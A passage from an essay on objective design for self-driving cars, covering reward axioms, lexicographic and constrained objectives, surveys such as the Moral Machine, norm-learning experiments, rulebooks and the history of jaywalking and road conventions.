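Both weightings rank the repaved street above the current street, but they differ on whether either is better than the bus route, which is exactly the planner's pattern. Wang suggests an agent that holds many slightly different reward functions and treats a choice as hard when they rank the options differently, but nobody has tested this idea yet.

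Someone would still have to decide which weightings to admit. If the designer allows only weights near 0.6 and 0.4, the conflict disappears and the street ranks first. Wang also accepts that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to a human, because that would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous. The idea is more useful before the car is on the road, when engineers choose the weights. According to Wang, engineers now set the weights by running test scenarios, and no one claims the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

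People can sometimes resolve the conflict by looking at their options more closely. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models an agent that values two things and doesn't know how to trade them off. The agent can split a broad option into more specific ones, one of which may do better on both values. For example, "a faster bus route" covers both diesel and electric buses, and an electric bus on a slightly different timetable might satisfy everyone. The agent has reason to look unless it is certain that no such option exists. A meeting of residents could reach a decision this way without agreeing on how to weight their goals.

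### Values with no common unit

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues connect completeness to an old worry in ethics. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and it's hard to see how a single scale could measure the value of both a walk on the beach and breakfast. They conclude that anyone who writes a goal as a reward function must reject the idea that some values are incomparable or incommensurable. They don't want to abandon reward, but they advise researchers to be aware of this limitation and open to other ways of describing goals.

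I think this conclusion is right, but completeness is only part of the reason, because the exchange rate between values comes from continuity. Completeness requires that people can rank every pair of options, and they can do this even when two values lack a common unit. Nobody needs an exchange rate between comfort and human life to know that a smoother ride isn't worth a death. A rule that always puts life first and uses comfort only to break ties is complete, yet it sets no such rate.

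In the earlier example of the car at the four-way stop, clearing the junction at once was worth 10 and waiting three seconds first was worth 7. Under continuity, some gamble between clearing it at once and a collision is exactly as good as waiting. If a collision is worth −50, the break-even risk is 5%, because 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7. If it is worth −1,000,000, the break-even risk is about 3 in a million. The designer can make the acceptable risk as small as they like by raising the penalty, but no finite penalty makes it zero.

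### Putting safety first

Some people would reject any such trade. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows how to represent their preferences. It assumes that one outcome, such as a fatal crash, is infinitely bad, so any gamble with some chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe option. These preferences violate continuity, so no single number can represent them, but a pair of numbers can. The agent first compares the probability of avoiding the crash, and considers expected reward only if those probabilities are equal. The paper calls this a lexicographic objective because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

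Without continuity, there is still a best policy that depends only on the current state and doesn't need to randomise, as with an ordinary reward, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. In practice, however, exact ties in risk are rare. Every drive carries some danger, so a car that puts safety strictly first will stay in the parking space, where the danger is lower, and journey time will never affect what it does. Knox and colleagues criticised published rewards that favoured a drive ending in a crash over staying parked, and this objective has the opposite fault. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves say that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that people cannot trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

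A more practical rule is to set a limit on one goal and maximise another within it, but such rules can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example. In an invented example with the same structure, a city wants a taxi fleet to carry as many passengers as possible while delaying buses by no more than 2 minutes on average.

| Plan | Passengers | Average bus delay | Within the limit? |
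|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 minutes | Yes |
| B | 100 | 3 minutes | No |
| C | 50 | 1 minute | Yes |
| A or C, by coin toss | 55 | 1.5 minutes | Yes |
| B or C, by coin toss | 75 | 2 minutes | Yes |

The city prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But it prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C, because both tosses are within the limit and the one with B carries more passengers. Under independence, mixing C into both options could not have reversed the order. Limits like this are common in public policy, and the city's preferences are reasonable. The drawback is that the best policy under such a limit may need to act at random and may depend on where the car starts.

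Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare such alternatives as languages for describing goals. They class lexicographic, constrained and risk-sensitive objectives as more expressive than Markov reward. They also point out that much of the appeal of Markov reward has been computational, because it suits dynamic programming, a family of efficient methods that solve a long problem one step at a time. That is a good reason for an engineer to try Markov reward first, but it has no bearing on whether Markov reward can express the goal.

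### Sharing traffic between two streets

So far the question has been which outcomes people prefer. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues began instead with a particular environment and asked whether a Markov reward could express a given task there. They considered three notions of a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score higher than every other policy
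- an ordering of policies, from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning particular sequences of states and actions, which may also leave some pairs unranked

For each notion, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. This example is easy to turn into a traffic problem.

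A delivery car crosses a neighbourhood every morning and every evening, by Elm Street or Oak Street. To share the burden, residents want it to use each street once a day, in either order. The car receives a reward of a for Elm in the morning, b for Oak in the morning, c for Elm in the evening and d for Oak in the evening. The acceptable policies score a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones score a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones.

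The difficulty disappears if the evening state records which street the car used that morning. The designer can then give 1 point for using the other street and 0 for using the same one. Bowling and colleagues also note that enlarging the state resolves examples of this type. A single number was therefore enough, but the state left out information the car needed, as it did when the car couldn't see another driver wave. Engineers still have to know that residents care about sharing before they can know what the car needs to remember.

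Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all conditions, a Markov reward could express only some of these sets, and it could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Their efficient algorithms find a suitable reward or report that none exists, but the designer must know the environment exactly. That requirement matters for a fleet that operates in several cities, because they proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately while no single reward works in all of them.

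### The compromise that no weights select

The most common way to combine goals is to give each one a weight and add them up. Suppose that a town can choose among three policies, and scores each on quiet and then on speed:

- closing the street to through traffic: (10, 0)
- running a fast bus lane: (0, 10)
- running a slow bus: (4, 4)

If quiet has a weight of w and speed has a weight of 1 − w, the closed street scores 10w, the bus lane scores 10(1 − w), and the slow bus always scores 4. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5 and beats the slow bus. However an engineer adjusts the weights, the result will be a closed street or a bus lane, and never the slow bus that many residents would have accepted.

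The example has a well-known limit, because the town could toss a fair coin each day to choose between the closed street and the bus lane. The average result would be (5, 5), which is better than the slow bus on both goals. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* notes that weights can recover all the best trade-offs when policies can randomise in this way. A daily coin toss might be sensible for something the town can change every day, but randomising is much less attractive for a decision made once, since residents would get one extreme or the other rather than the average.

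A designer can also use a single number to select the slow bus, as long as it isn't a weighted sum. If each policy is scored by the lower of its two results, the extremes score 0 and the slow bus scores 4. A coin toss between the extremes also scores 0, because either result leaves one group with nothing. To use this score as a Markov reward, the designer has to keep running totals for quiet and speed in the state and give the reward at the end. The example therefore counts strongly against fixed weights but only weakly against the reward hypothesis. The choice of formula also matters, because scoring by the lower result reflects a view of fairness that many people would dispute.

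### Is reward enough?

A public dispute over whether a single number is adequate began in 2021, when the computer scientists David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published "Reward is enough". They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. This claim about where intelligence comes from is broader than Sutton's earlier claim about how to describe goals.

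"Reward is Enough" describes an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn about tides, make tools, persuade people to help and even found a company. A simple reward in a rich enough world could therefore produce very general abilities. The paper argues that conflicting goals can also fit in one reward, since "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", along with different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. It treats methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases, and favours solving the general problem.

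Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the general case is instead a list of rewards. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards, but the reverse is not true. They added that weighted sums miss some compromises and that no single number can represent a strict priority. They agreed that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation. But they found the pebble story alarming because it closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

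The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues could be right that reward maximisation produces intelligence even if no single reward captures what a town wants from its traffic. Even with a list of rewards, an agent must still choose one action. Vamplew and colleagues have it choose with a utility function, and if that function gives each outcome a number, the choice again depends on a single number.

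A single reward may be enough for a self-driving car, but the practical argument that Vamplew and colleagues make for separate scores still holds. An agent that keeps travel time, energy use and expected harm separate can learn good policies for many different trade-offs, and can switch quickly when people change their minds. After an accident, investigators can see which trade-off the car was making and what it would have done under another. Much of this is lost if the designer has already added the scores together. Vamplew and colleagues add that the car's engineers are mostly neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not bear final responsibility for putting it on the road, so other people need to see the available trade-offs.

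### A reward for behaviour already chosen

All of these impossibility results have a simple counterpart. For any policy that assigns one definite action to each state, a reward function can give the agent +1 for taking that action and −1 for doing anything else, so following the policy earns the highest possible reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point this out themselves, and say that the reward hypothesis is true if a goal just means desired behaviour of this kind.

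If a town decides how cars should behave at a school crossing, an engineer can write a reward for that behaviour, however the town reached its decision. But somebody has to decide on the behaviour first, and the reward gives the car no guidance in a state that nobody thought about. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining a goal as behaviour leaves the agent little to work out beyond carrying out the policy. A reward is most useful when it specifies what matters and lets the agent find out how to act in unfamiliar situations, but the axioms apply again to rewards of that kind.

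The proofs partly support Gilbert's doubts about the single number, but they don't show that anyone has to deliberate. One executive's preferences could satisfy all five axioms, whatever anyone else on the road wanted. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to goals that a designer sets for an agent, but this extension assumes a single designer with a single set of preferences. Whether the preferences of everyone in a town can be combined into one such set is a separate problem.

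The town should still have some say in the form of the objective. With a weighted sum, enough saved time can make up for any finite harm. If avoiding harm has strict priority, no amount of saved time can make up for it. With a limit on harm, any harm below the limit is not penalized. Residents can argue about which of these they want for their street without knowing the mathematics, and an engineer who picks one because it is easier to compute makes that decision for them.

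## What can data and simulation tell a car about how to drive?

A company that doesn't want its engineers to decide how much harm to accept for each minute saved could ask the public, or study how people already behave on the road. Researchers have tried both. Gilbert's case for deliberation depends on the claim that data and computation can only recover existing standards, so it matters how far these projects got.

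### Forty million choices

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve. Either way, it would kill one group of up to five characters and spare another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred.

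Visitors saw 13 dilemmas in a session. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low social status, and women or men. The program also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each factor by averaging over the others.

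People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing the younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the older ones. Since one side had to die, this means people chose the young about three times in four. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers or to have the car stay on course.

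The answers varied by region. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one that includes Latin America. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues attribute this to those people's experience of rules that are often broken without punishment. If so, the survey partly measures how people have adapted to the streets they know. The researchers also expect that preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed identifiable people.

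The visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction between victims by age. The survey shows that this rule conflicts with a common preference, but even a perfect sample would not solve the harder problem of which should give way. Awad and colleagues don't claim that the public's preference should prevail, but they advise policymakers who give children no special status to be ready to explain why, and to expect a backlash when a car kills a child.

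### Turning answers into a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, went further and used the website's data to make the car's decision. Philosophers have not agreed on the right principles, so they proposed to aggregate people's opinions instead. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, and their method has four steps:

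1. **Collect.** People compare pairs of outcomes. The system describes each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls or male athletes who would die and whether they were crossing legally.
2. **Learn.** The system estimates a weight for each feature for each person. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features. The probability that the person prefers outcome x to outcome z is Φ(score of x − score of z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 84%.
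3. **Summarise.** The system averages everyone's weights into a single set.
4. **Choose.** In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest.

The car gets to the last step only if it has no technical way out and the law doesn't settle the matter.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once step 3 has produced a single model, even though different rules can in general pick different winners from the same votes. The model's highest-scoring outcome wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never counts extra support against an outcome.

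But the averaging in step 3 is also a way of combining preferences. Suppose two people prefer A to B with a gap of 1 each, and a third prefers B with a gap of 2.2. The average gap is (1 + 1 − 2.2) / 3 = −0.07, so the car picks B. If each person voted for their favourite, A would win by two to one. Even if they voted with the probabilities in step 2, A would get about 57% of the vote. Averaging lets one strong preference outweigh two weaker ones, and people would disagree about whether it should.

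Such conflicts seem to be rare in practice. In 3,000 test cases, the average model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two outcomes, and 95.1% of the time with ten. Nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the test cases, so these figures measure how well one model summarises the individual models, not how well it matches real votes.

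The individual models may also be poor. In a separate test with 20 simulated voters and 20 features, the system found the correct winner 74.6% of the time using 30 comparisons from each voter. The website's visitors supplied only about 14 each. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people, which is less reasonable for mistakes that most visitors share than for random ones.

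*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that grading an algorithm by its closeness to survey data treats the data as a proxy for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues can answer that they want a collective choice, and that a vote can create a standard where none existed. That is a good answer for a real vote, but the 1.3 million "voters" had filled in a survey on the website, whose original purpose was to study how people make ethical decisions. The idea of using their answers to automate decisions came later, and a pedestrian who never visited the site has little reason to feel bound by the result.

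Before collecting any answers, the designers had also chosen which features people could respond to. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that it is contentious to let gender and profession affect who dies. Discussing another model of the same data, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that omitting race and ethnicity is an ethical choice too. That choice is surely right, but the designers can't have learned it from the answers.

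### When equal treatment is an option

The website gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to choose which group the car should save, as on the website, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people.

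In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't. An equally accurate wording of the third would have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, where the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status, but on half the questions support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points.

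Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors could have expressed a belief in equality by ignoring age and choosing on some other difference between the groups. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. They also had data from 585,531 visitors who, after the dilemmas, could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most still favoured the young. On social status, their earlier choices had favoured high-status characters, but the most common slider position was the midpoint.

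Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier answers, and this may have drawn people's responses towards those answers. The researchers checked this by looking only at sliders that people had moved, and found much the same pattern.

A designer who asks the public about age can get a large majority for equal treatment or a clear preference for the young, depending on how the question is asked. On status, Awad and colleagues prefer the slider answers, because they think visitors would be unhappy if a car acted on their bias against low-status victims. This is the researchers' own judgement about which answers deserve respect, and it is a sensible one.

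### Crashes and ordinary risks

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that crash dilemmas are the wrong focus for the ethics of driving, and that the choice of objectives and of trade-offs between values matters far more. A self-driving car makes a long series of decisions, sees only part of its surroundings and works with probabilities, whereas a person in a dilemma makes one decision and knows exactly what each option will cause. To train a car for dilemmas, engineers would have to simulate them hundreds or thousands of times and reward the right response, but "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help".

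Awad and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They argued that nobody knows how often such dilemmas occur, and that people need to agree on how to handle them even if they are extremely rare. They added that cars will also have to distribute risk in the more common situations where harm is possible but not inevitable.

This answers the complaint that dilemmas are rare, but it makes Roff's other complaint more pressing. Suppose a car passing a cyclist can move 30 centimetres further out. This slightly reduces the danger to the cyclist but slightly increases the danger of hitting an oncoming car. A fleet would make this choice thousands of times a day. The website's dilemmas contain no such choices because every death in them is certain. Awad and colleagues call this assumption technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable.

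A designer could try to extend people's survey answers to small risks by treating a one-in-a-million chance of a death as exactly a millionth as bad as the death, as a system does when it maximises expected reward. But Roff cites the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment in which people's choices between gambles violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The people surveyed may therefore not accept this way of extending their answers.

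### Who goes first

Another approach is to watch people deal with one another in traffic and work out what makes an encounter go well. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, had 96 people play a game in pairs. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that crossed, and they could change only their speed. Each player started with 50 points and lost points while speeding up or slowing down. The first to get across gained 50. A collision wiped out both scores and cost the vehicle player 100 points and the pedestrian player 150.

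The researchers sorted 3,456 of these encounters by the two players' combined score and looked for what distinguished the good ones. They found three features:

- **Predictability.** It became clear early on who would cross first. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, over three outcomes: pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision. If all three are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, it is 0.57.
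- **Complementary attitudes.** One player pushed ahead and the other gave way. An angle represented each player's attitude, from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism, and in good encounters the two angles added up to about 90°.
- **Awareness of advantage.** The player who was closer or faster at the start usually went first.

Yang and colleagues put these features into the instructions for a large language model, then trained a smaller, faster program to copy its decisions. When 24 new participants played against this program, the combined scores were 43% higher than when people played each other. Programs that imitated the human players did worse in simulated games, even if they learned only from the best encounters.

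The program helped people do better than they normally do, at least by the game's scoring rule. This is a difficulty for the claim that computation can only recover existing standards. But the researchers had written that rule, and it determined which encounters counted as good.

They then trained two agents by reinforcement learning. One had a reward based on the task, and the other had additional terms for the social norms. The designers set these weights:

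| Term in the reward | Task agent | Norm agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own final score | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Progress along the path | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Improvement in own expected score | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Penalty for predicted risk of collision | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Penalty for changing speed | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Penalty for switching actions | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Improvement in both players' expected score | – | 0.010 |
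| Penalty for unpredictability | – | 0.010 |
| Penalty for attitudes that do not complement each other | – | 0.020 |

During training, the task agent's collision probability settled at about 0.15 and the norm agent's at about 0.05. In simulated games against other programs, the norm agent scored highest of ten strategies, both for itself and for the two players combined. The task agent's own score was fairly high, but its combined score was notably lower. Yang and colleagues conclude that optimising for the task alone is not enough to produce socially coordinated behaviour.

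The experiment doesn't establish this as clearly as they suggest. Besides adding the norms, they doubled the weight on predicted collisions and reduced the weight on progress, and either change could make an agent more careful. A fairer test would give both agents the same weights on the terms they share. The reinforcement-learning agents also never played against people.

Even if the norm terms do explain the difference, the result is evidence that the choice of reward terms matters, not that a reward can't express norms, because the norm terms are themselves part of a reward function. The task agent's reward gave no credit for the other player's score, and the agent often did well at the other player's expense. An engineer could predict this without any norms, and the engineer's employer or the city can decide before training starts whether a car's reward should account for other people's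 delays.

A program playing against a copy of itself scored much better when its instructions included awareness of advantage, because otherwise both copies tended to do the same thing. So two identical drivers need something to tell them apart. But the best possible combined score is 150 whoever crosses first, so the score can't be used to decide who should yield.

Part of the rule in the instructions was that the vehicle should be more assertive because it loses fewer points in a collision. This matches how people played. It also means that pedestrians give way because they would be hurt more, and Gilbert thinks fear of being hurt shaped today's customs. A town that gives pedestrians priority has decided that this is a bad reason for them to give way, and more rounds of the same game would not have produced that decision.

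### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy, developed a method that makes such decisions easier to see. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* defines a rule as a function that measures how badly a drive breaks it. The function might measure the time the car spends above 45 km/h for a speed limit, or the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies for avoiding harm. A *rulebook* ranks the rules by importance, but can leave some pairs unranked. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a more important rule that it breaks less badly. When every rule has its own rank, this is a lexicographic objective, like the strict priority for safety discussed earlier.

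In one of their examples, an obstacle stands in the car's lane. The car has four possible paths, and 1 means that a path breaks the rule:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose that getting past the obstacle matters most, length matters least, and nobody has ranked the lane line against clearance. Then b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better than d, but neither b nor c is better than the other. The car squeezes past on b if the lane line matters more than clearance, and crosses the line on c if clearance matters more.

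In a second example, with higher stakes, the car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane, both moving slowly towards it. It can't stop in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the oncoming lane, where it has more distance to brake and so hits at a lower speed. If the rulebook ranks collisions that would be the car's fault as worse, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. We can learn from crash data how much faster that impact would be, but not whether avoiding blame justifies it.

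People's judgements of ordinary driving could help with some rankings. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of 92 traffic scenarios with several ways of driving through each. Several annotators stated their preferences between pairs of drives. The paper uses these preferences to compare several interpretable machine-learning models with a rulebook that experts wrote without reference to the data.

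This is closer to everyday driving than the Moral Machine is, and it lets the data count as evidence against the experts. If most annotators preferred path c to path b, a rulebook that put the lane line first would conflict with their preferences. The designers would then have to choose between correcting the rulebook, which might be reasonable for a parked van, and overruling the annotators, which might be reasonable where crossing the line is illegal. If the annotators were evenly split, their preferences alone wouldn't show the designers why.

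Censi and colleagues are open to learning much of a rulebook from data. They suggest learning details such as the minimum clearance from an obstacle, so that a car can adapt to the local driving culture. They keep the safety rules at the top priority so that bad data can't override them. At the time, the company's cars used about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that they would need about 200 to cover Massachusetts or Singapore completely, in about a dozen groups ranked by priority.

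These engineers considered every priority below human safety open to discussion. They also concluded that the most important rules and rankings, especially on safety and liability, should be set by national and global regulations "developed after an informed public discourse", not by engineers. Manufacturers could treat the rest as implementation details. This is good support for Gilbert, because the engineers had a working method for building the objective and no stake in the philosophical argument, and they still wanted someone else to decide part of it.

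Data can help a car predict what a pedestrian will do, make its own intentions clear early and choose a clearance that other drivers find normal. In each of these projects, though, the researchers had already decided which features people could respond to, whose score counted or which drives to compare. Copying local drivers is probably fine when the car is passing a parked van, but with a cyclist it will learn to pass as closely as those drivers do now, which may be exactly what cyclists object to.

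## How have the rules of the road been settled in practice?

A car that learns from today's drivers also learns their view of who belongs in the road. In American cities that view is about a century old, and people fought over it. Gilbert uses the fight as a precedent, arguing that cars "broke" the roads of the time, that the idea of the jaywalker emerged, and that self-driving cars will change how roads work again. If agreement on such matters comes from deliberation, the history of jaywalking should contain plenty of it.

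### Who belonged in the street

In 1920 a Milwaukee schoolteacher, Bessie Buckley, wrote to her newspaper to ask whether streets were only for "commercial and pleasure traffic". *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) uses her letter to show that the question was still open. Most city residents saw the street as a public space for anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others, including children at play. Most judges agreed. One in Chicago ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists". Juries usually made the driver pay, and in 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was 10 miles per hour.

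People bought cars because cars were faster than horses, so ordinary driving conflicted with the accepted use of streets. Norton estimates that traffic probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

In 1923, Cincinnati voted on a proposed law requiring every car to have a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. More than a tenth of the city's population, 42,000 people, had signed petitions for it. Local car interests paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by seven to one, according to a newspaper headline of the time.

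The petition still frightened the car industry and its allies, who called themselves "motordom". They concluded that they had to change people's idea of what a street was for, since laws had not worked. Most pedestrians ignored painted crosswalks, and in Kansas City some women used their parasols on policemen who tried to keep them out of the roadway.

Campaigners had more success with ridicule. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking. In San Francisco, campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock courtrooms on the street and lectured them in front of a crowd. At a New York safety parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. Defenders of pedestrians tried to popularise "jay driver" in reply, but they had no organisation like motordom behind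 them and the term did not last.

The industry also tried to influence accident statistics. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents. It used the completed forms to draw its own conclusions about who was to blame, then sent the results to the papers. George Graham, who proposed the scheme, had declared that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents before any forms came back. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90% of accidents. He thought such figures depended on the statistician's viewpoint.

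In Los Angeles, a traffic commission dominated by car interests hired a doctoral student, Miller McClintock, who drafted a code that took effect in January 1925. Downtown, pedestrians had to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. Where there was no signal, they could raise a hand to stop oncoming cars. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while the club educated the public, and in the last week of the delay every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks on the rules. Police then blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that passers-by would stare and laugh. Other cities copied the code. By 1930, Norton concludes, most people agreed, "readily or grudgingly", that streets were chiefly for motor vehicles.

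### Reasons and horsepower

Some of this was reasoned argument, in letters to newspapers, in courtrooms and before an election, and some of the arguments were good. The Boy Scouts correctly warned pedestrians, on printed cards, that cutting corners had been acceptable among horses but was now dangerous. Los Angeles voters approved money for tunnels so that children could walk to school safely. People also disputed what streets were for, and their views on that changed, so the dispute was a reappraisal of the frame in Gilbert's sense.

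But motordom could pay for advertisements and a national accident service, and pedestrians had nothing comparable. Ridicule works by embarrassing people, whether or not it convinces them. Cars were also dangerous, which gave drivers an advantage no law had granted. The Los Angeles code let pedestrians stop traffic by raising a hand, but the *Los Angeles Times* observed that no pedestrian believed the cars would stop, so nobody used the right.

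Other historians think the public had more say. Norton cites Scott Bottles, who concluded that in Los Angeles "the public decided" to make driving easier. Norton's evidence does not rule this out, and he concedes that the pro-car coverage in the *Los Angeles Times* may have reflected its readers' sympathies. The Cincinnati result is also hard to explain by advertising alone, since a margin of seven to one suggests that many people who owned no car voted against the device.

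The history therefore supports Gilbert's claim that a new technology can unsettle the norms of a domain. It gives much weaker support to the claim that consensus comes from deliberation, because the exchange of reasons was only one cause of the consensus Americans reached. Gilbert could reply that only a reasoned consensus counts, but by that standard Americans settled what their streets were for largely without consensus.

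### Rules that nobody had to decide

On another account, many rules of the road needed neither deliberation nor a campaign. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that some regularities persist because each person does best by following them as long as the others do. The economists Robert Sugden and Peyton Young later studied how such conventions could arise without anyone choosing them.

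Driving on one side of the road is the usual example. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Each gets 10 points if they pass safely and 0 if they block each other. The table lists the first driver's points, then the second's.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

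Let p be the probability that an oncoming driver keeps left. A driver then averages 10p points for keeping left and 10(1 − p) for keeping right, so keeping left is better whenever p is more than one half. If 90% of drivers keep left, a driver averages 9 points for keeping left and 1 for keeping right, and no one who keeps left gains by switching alone. The same is true with the sides reversed, so both conventions are stable.

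A convention can start by accident. In Young's models, people respond to what they have seen a few others do and occasionally make mistakes. If six of the last ten drivers happened to keep left, the next driver has a reason to keep left too, which gives later drivers more reason to do the same.

A worse convention can also survive. If two drivers who both kept right got 11 points each, left would still be the better choice for any driver who expected more than about 52% of the others to keep left. Leaving such a convention takes coordination. Sweden's government moved the country from left to right in September 1967 by making everyone switch on the same morning. It overrode a 1955 referendum in which about 83% of voters had chosen to stay on the left. Which side to drive on is the textbook example of a rule that nobody needs to decide, but it has sometimes been a political decision.

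Sugden applied similar reasoning to two drivers who meet at a crossroads and both want to go first. Any difference they can both see, such as which car is on the right, can decide who does. This reasoning accounts well for rules about taking turns and for signals such as a flash of the headlights.

The theory does less to explain speed limits, because a driver can often gain by speeding while everyone else obeys. Nor can it settle disputes like the one over jaywalking, where the possible conventions favour different people. Here is an invented game for a driver and a pedestrian at a place with no signal, with the driver's points first:

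| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver goes** | 5, 2 | −5, −100 |
| **Driver stops** | 0, 0 | 2, 5 |

"Cars first" is stable, because a driver who stopped for a waiting pedestrian would only lose time, and a pedestrian who stepped out would be hit. "Pedestrians first" is also stable, but it is harder to reach. With these numbers, a pedestrian does better by crossing only if the chance that the driver will stop is above 95%, while a driver does better by going if the chance that the pedestrian will wait is above 58%. So when neither is sure what the other will do, the pedestrian gives way.

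Different numbers would change these thresholds, but the pedestrian's will be higher as long as a collision hurts the pedestrian far more. This is roughly what happened to the raised hand in Los Angeles. The theory explains why drivers tend to win such contests but doesn't settle whether they should.

Cars that reliably stop for anyone, as in Gilbert's example, would put pedestrians well above the 95% threshold. A company could keep the old convention by programming its cars to stop less reliably.

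### Britain's careful and competent driver

Governments have begun to set standards for these companies. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024 (CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The Act requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles and to use it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall.

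The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, explains where the phrase came from. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, had proposed three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
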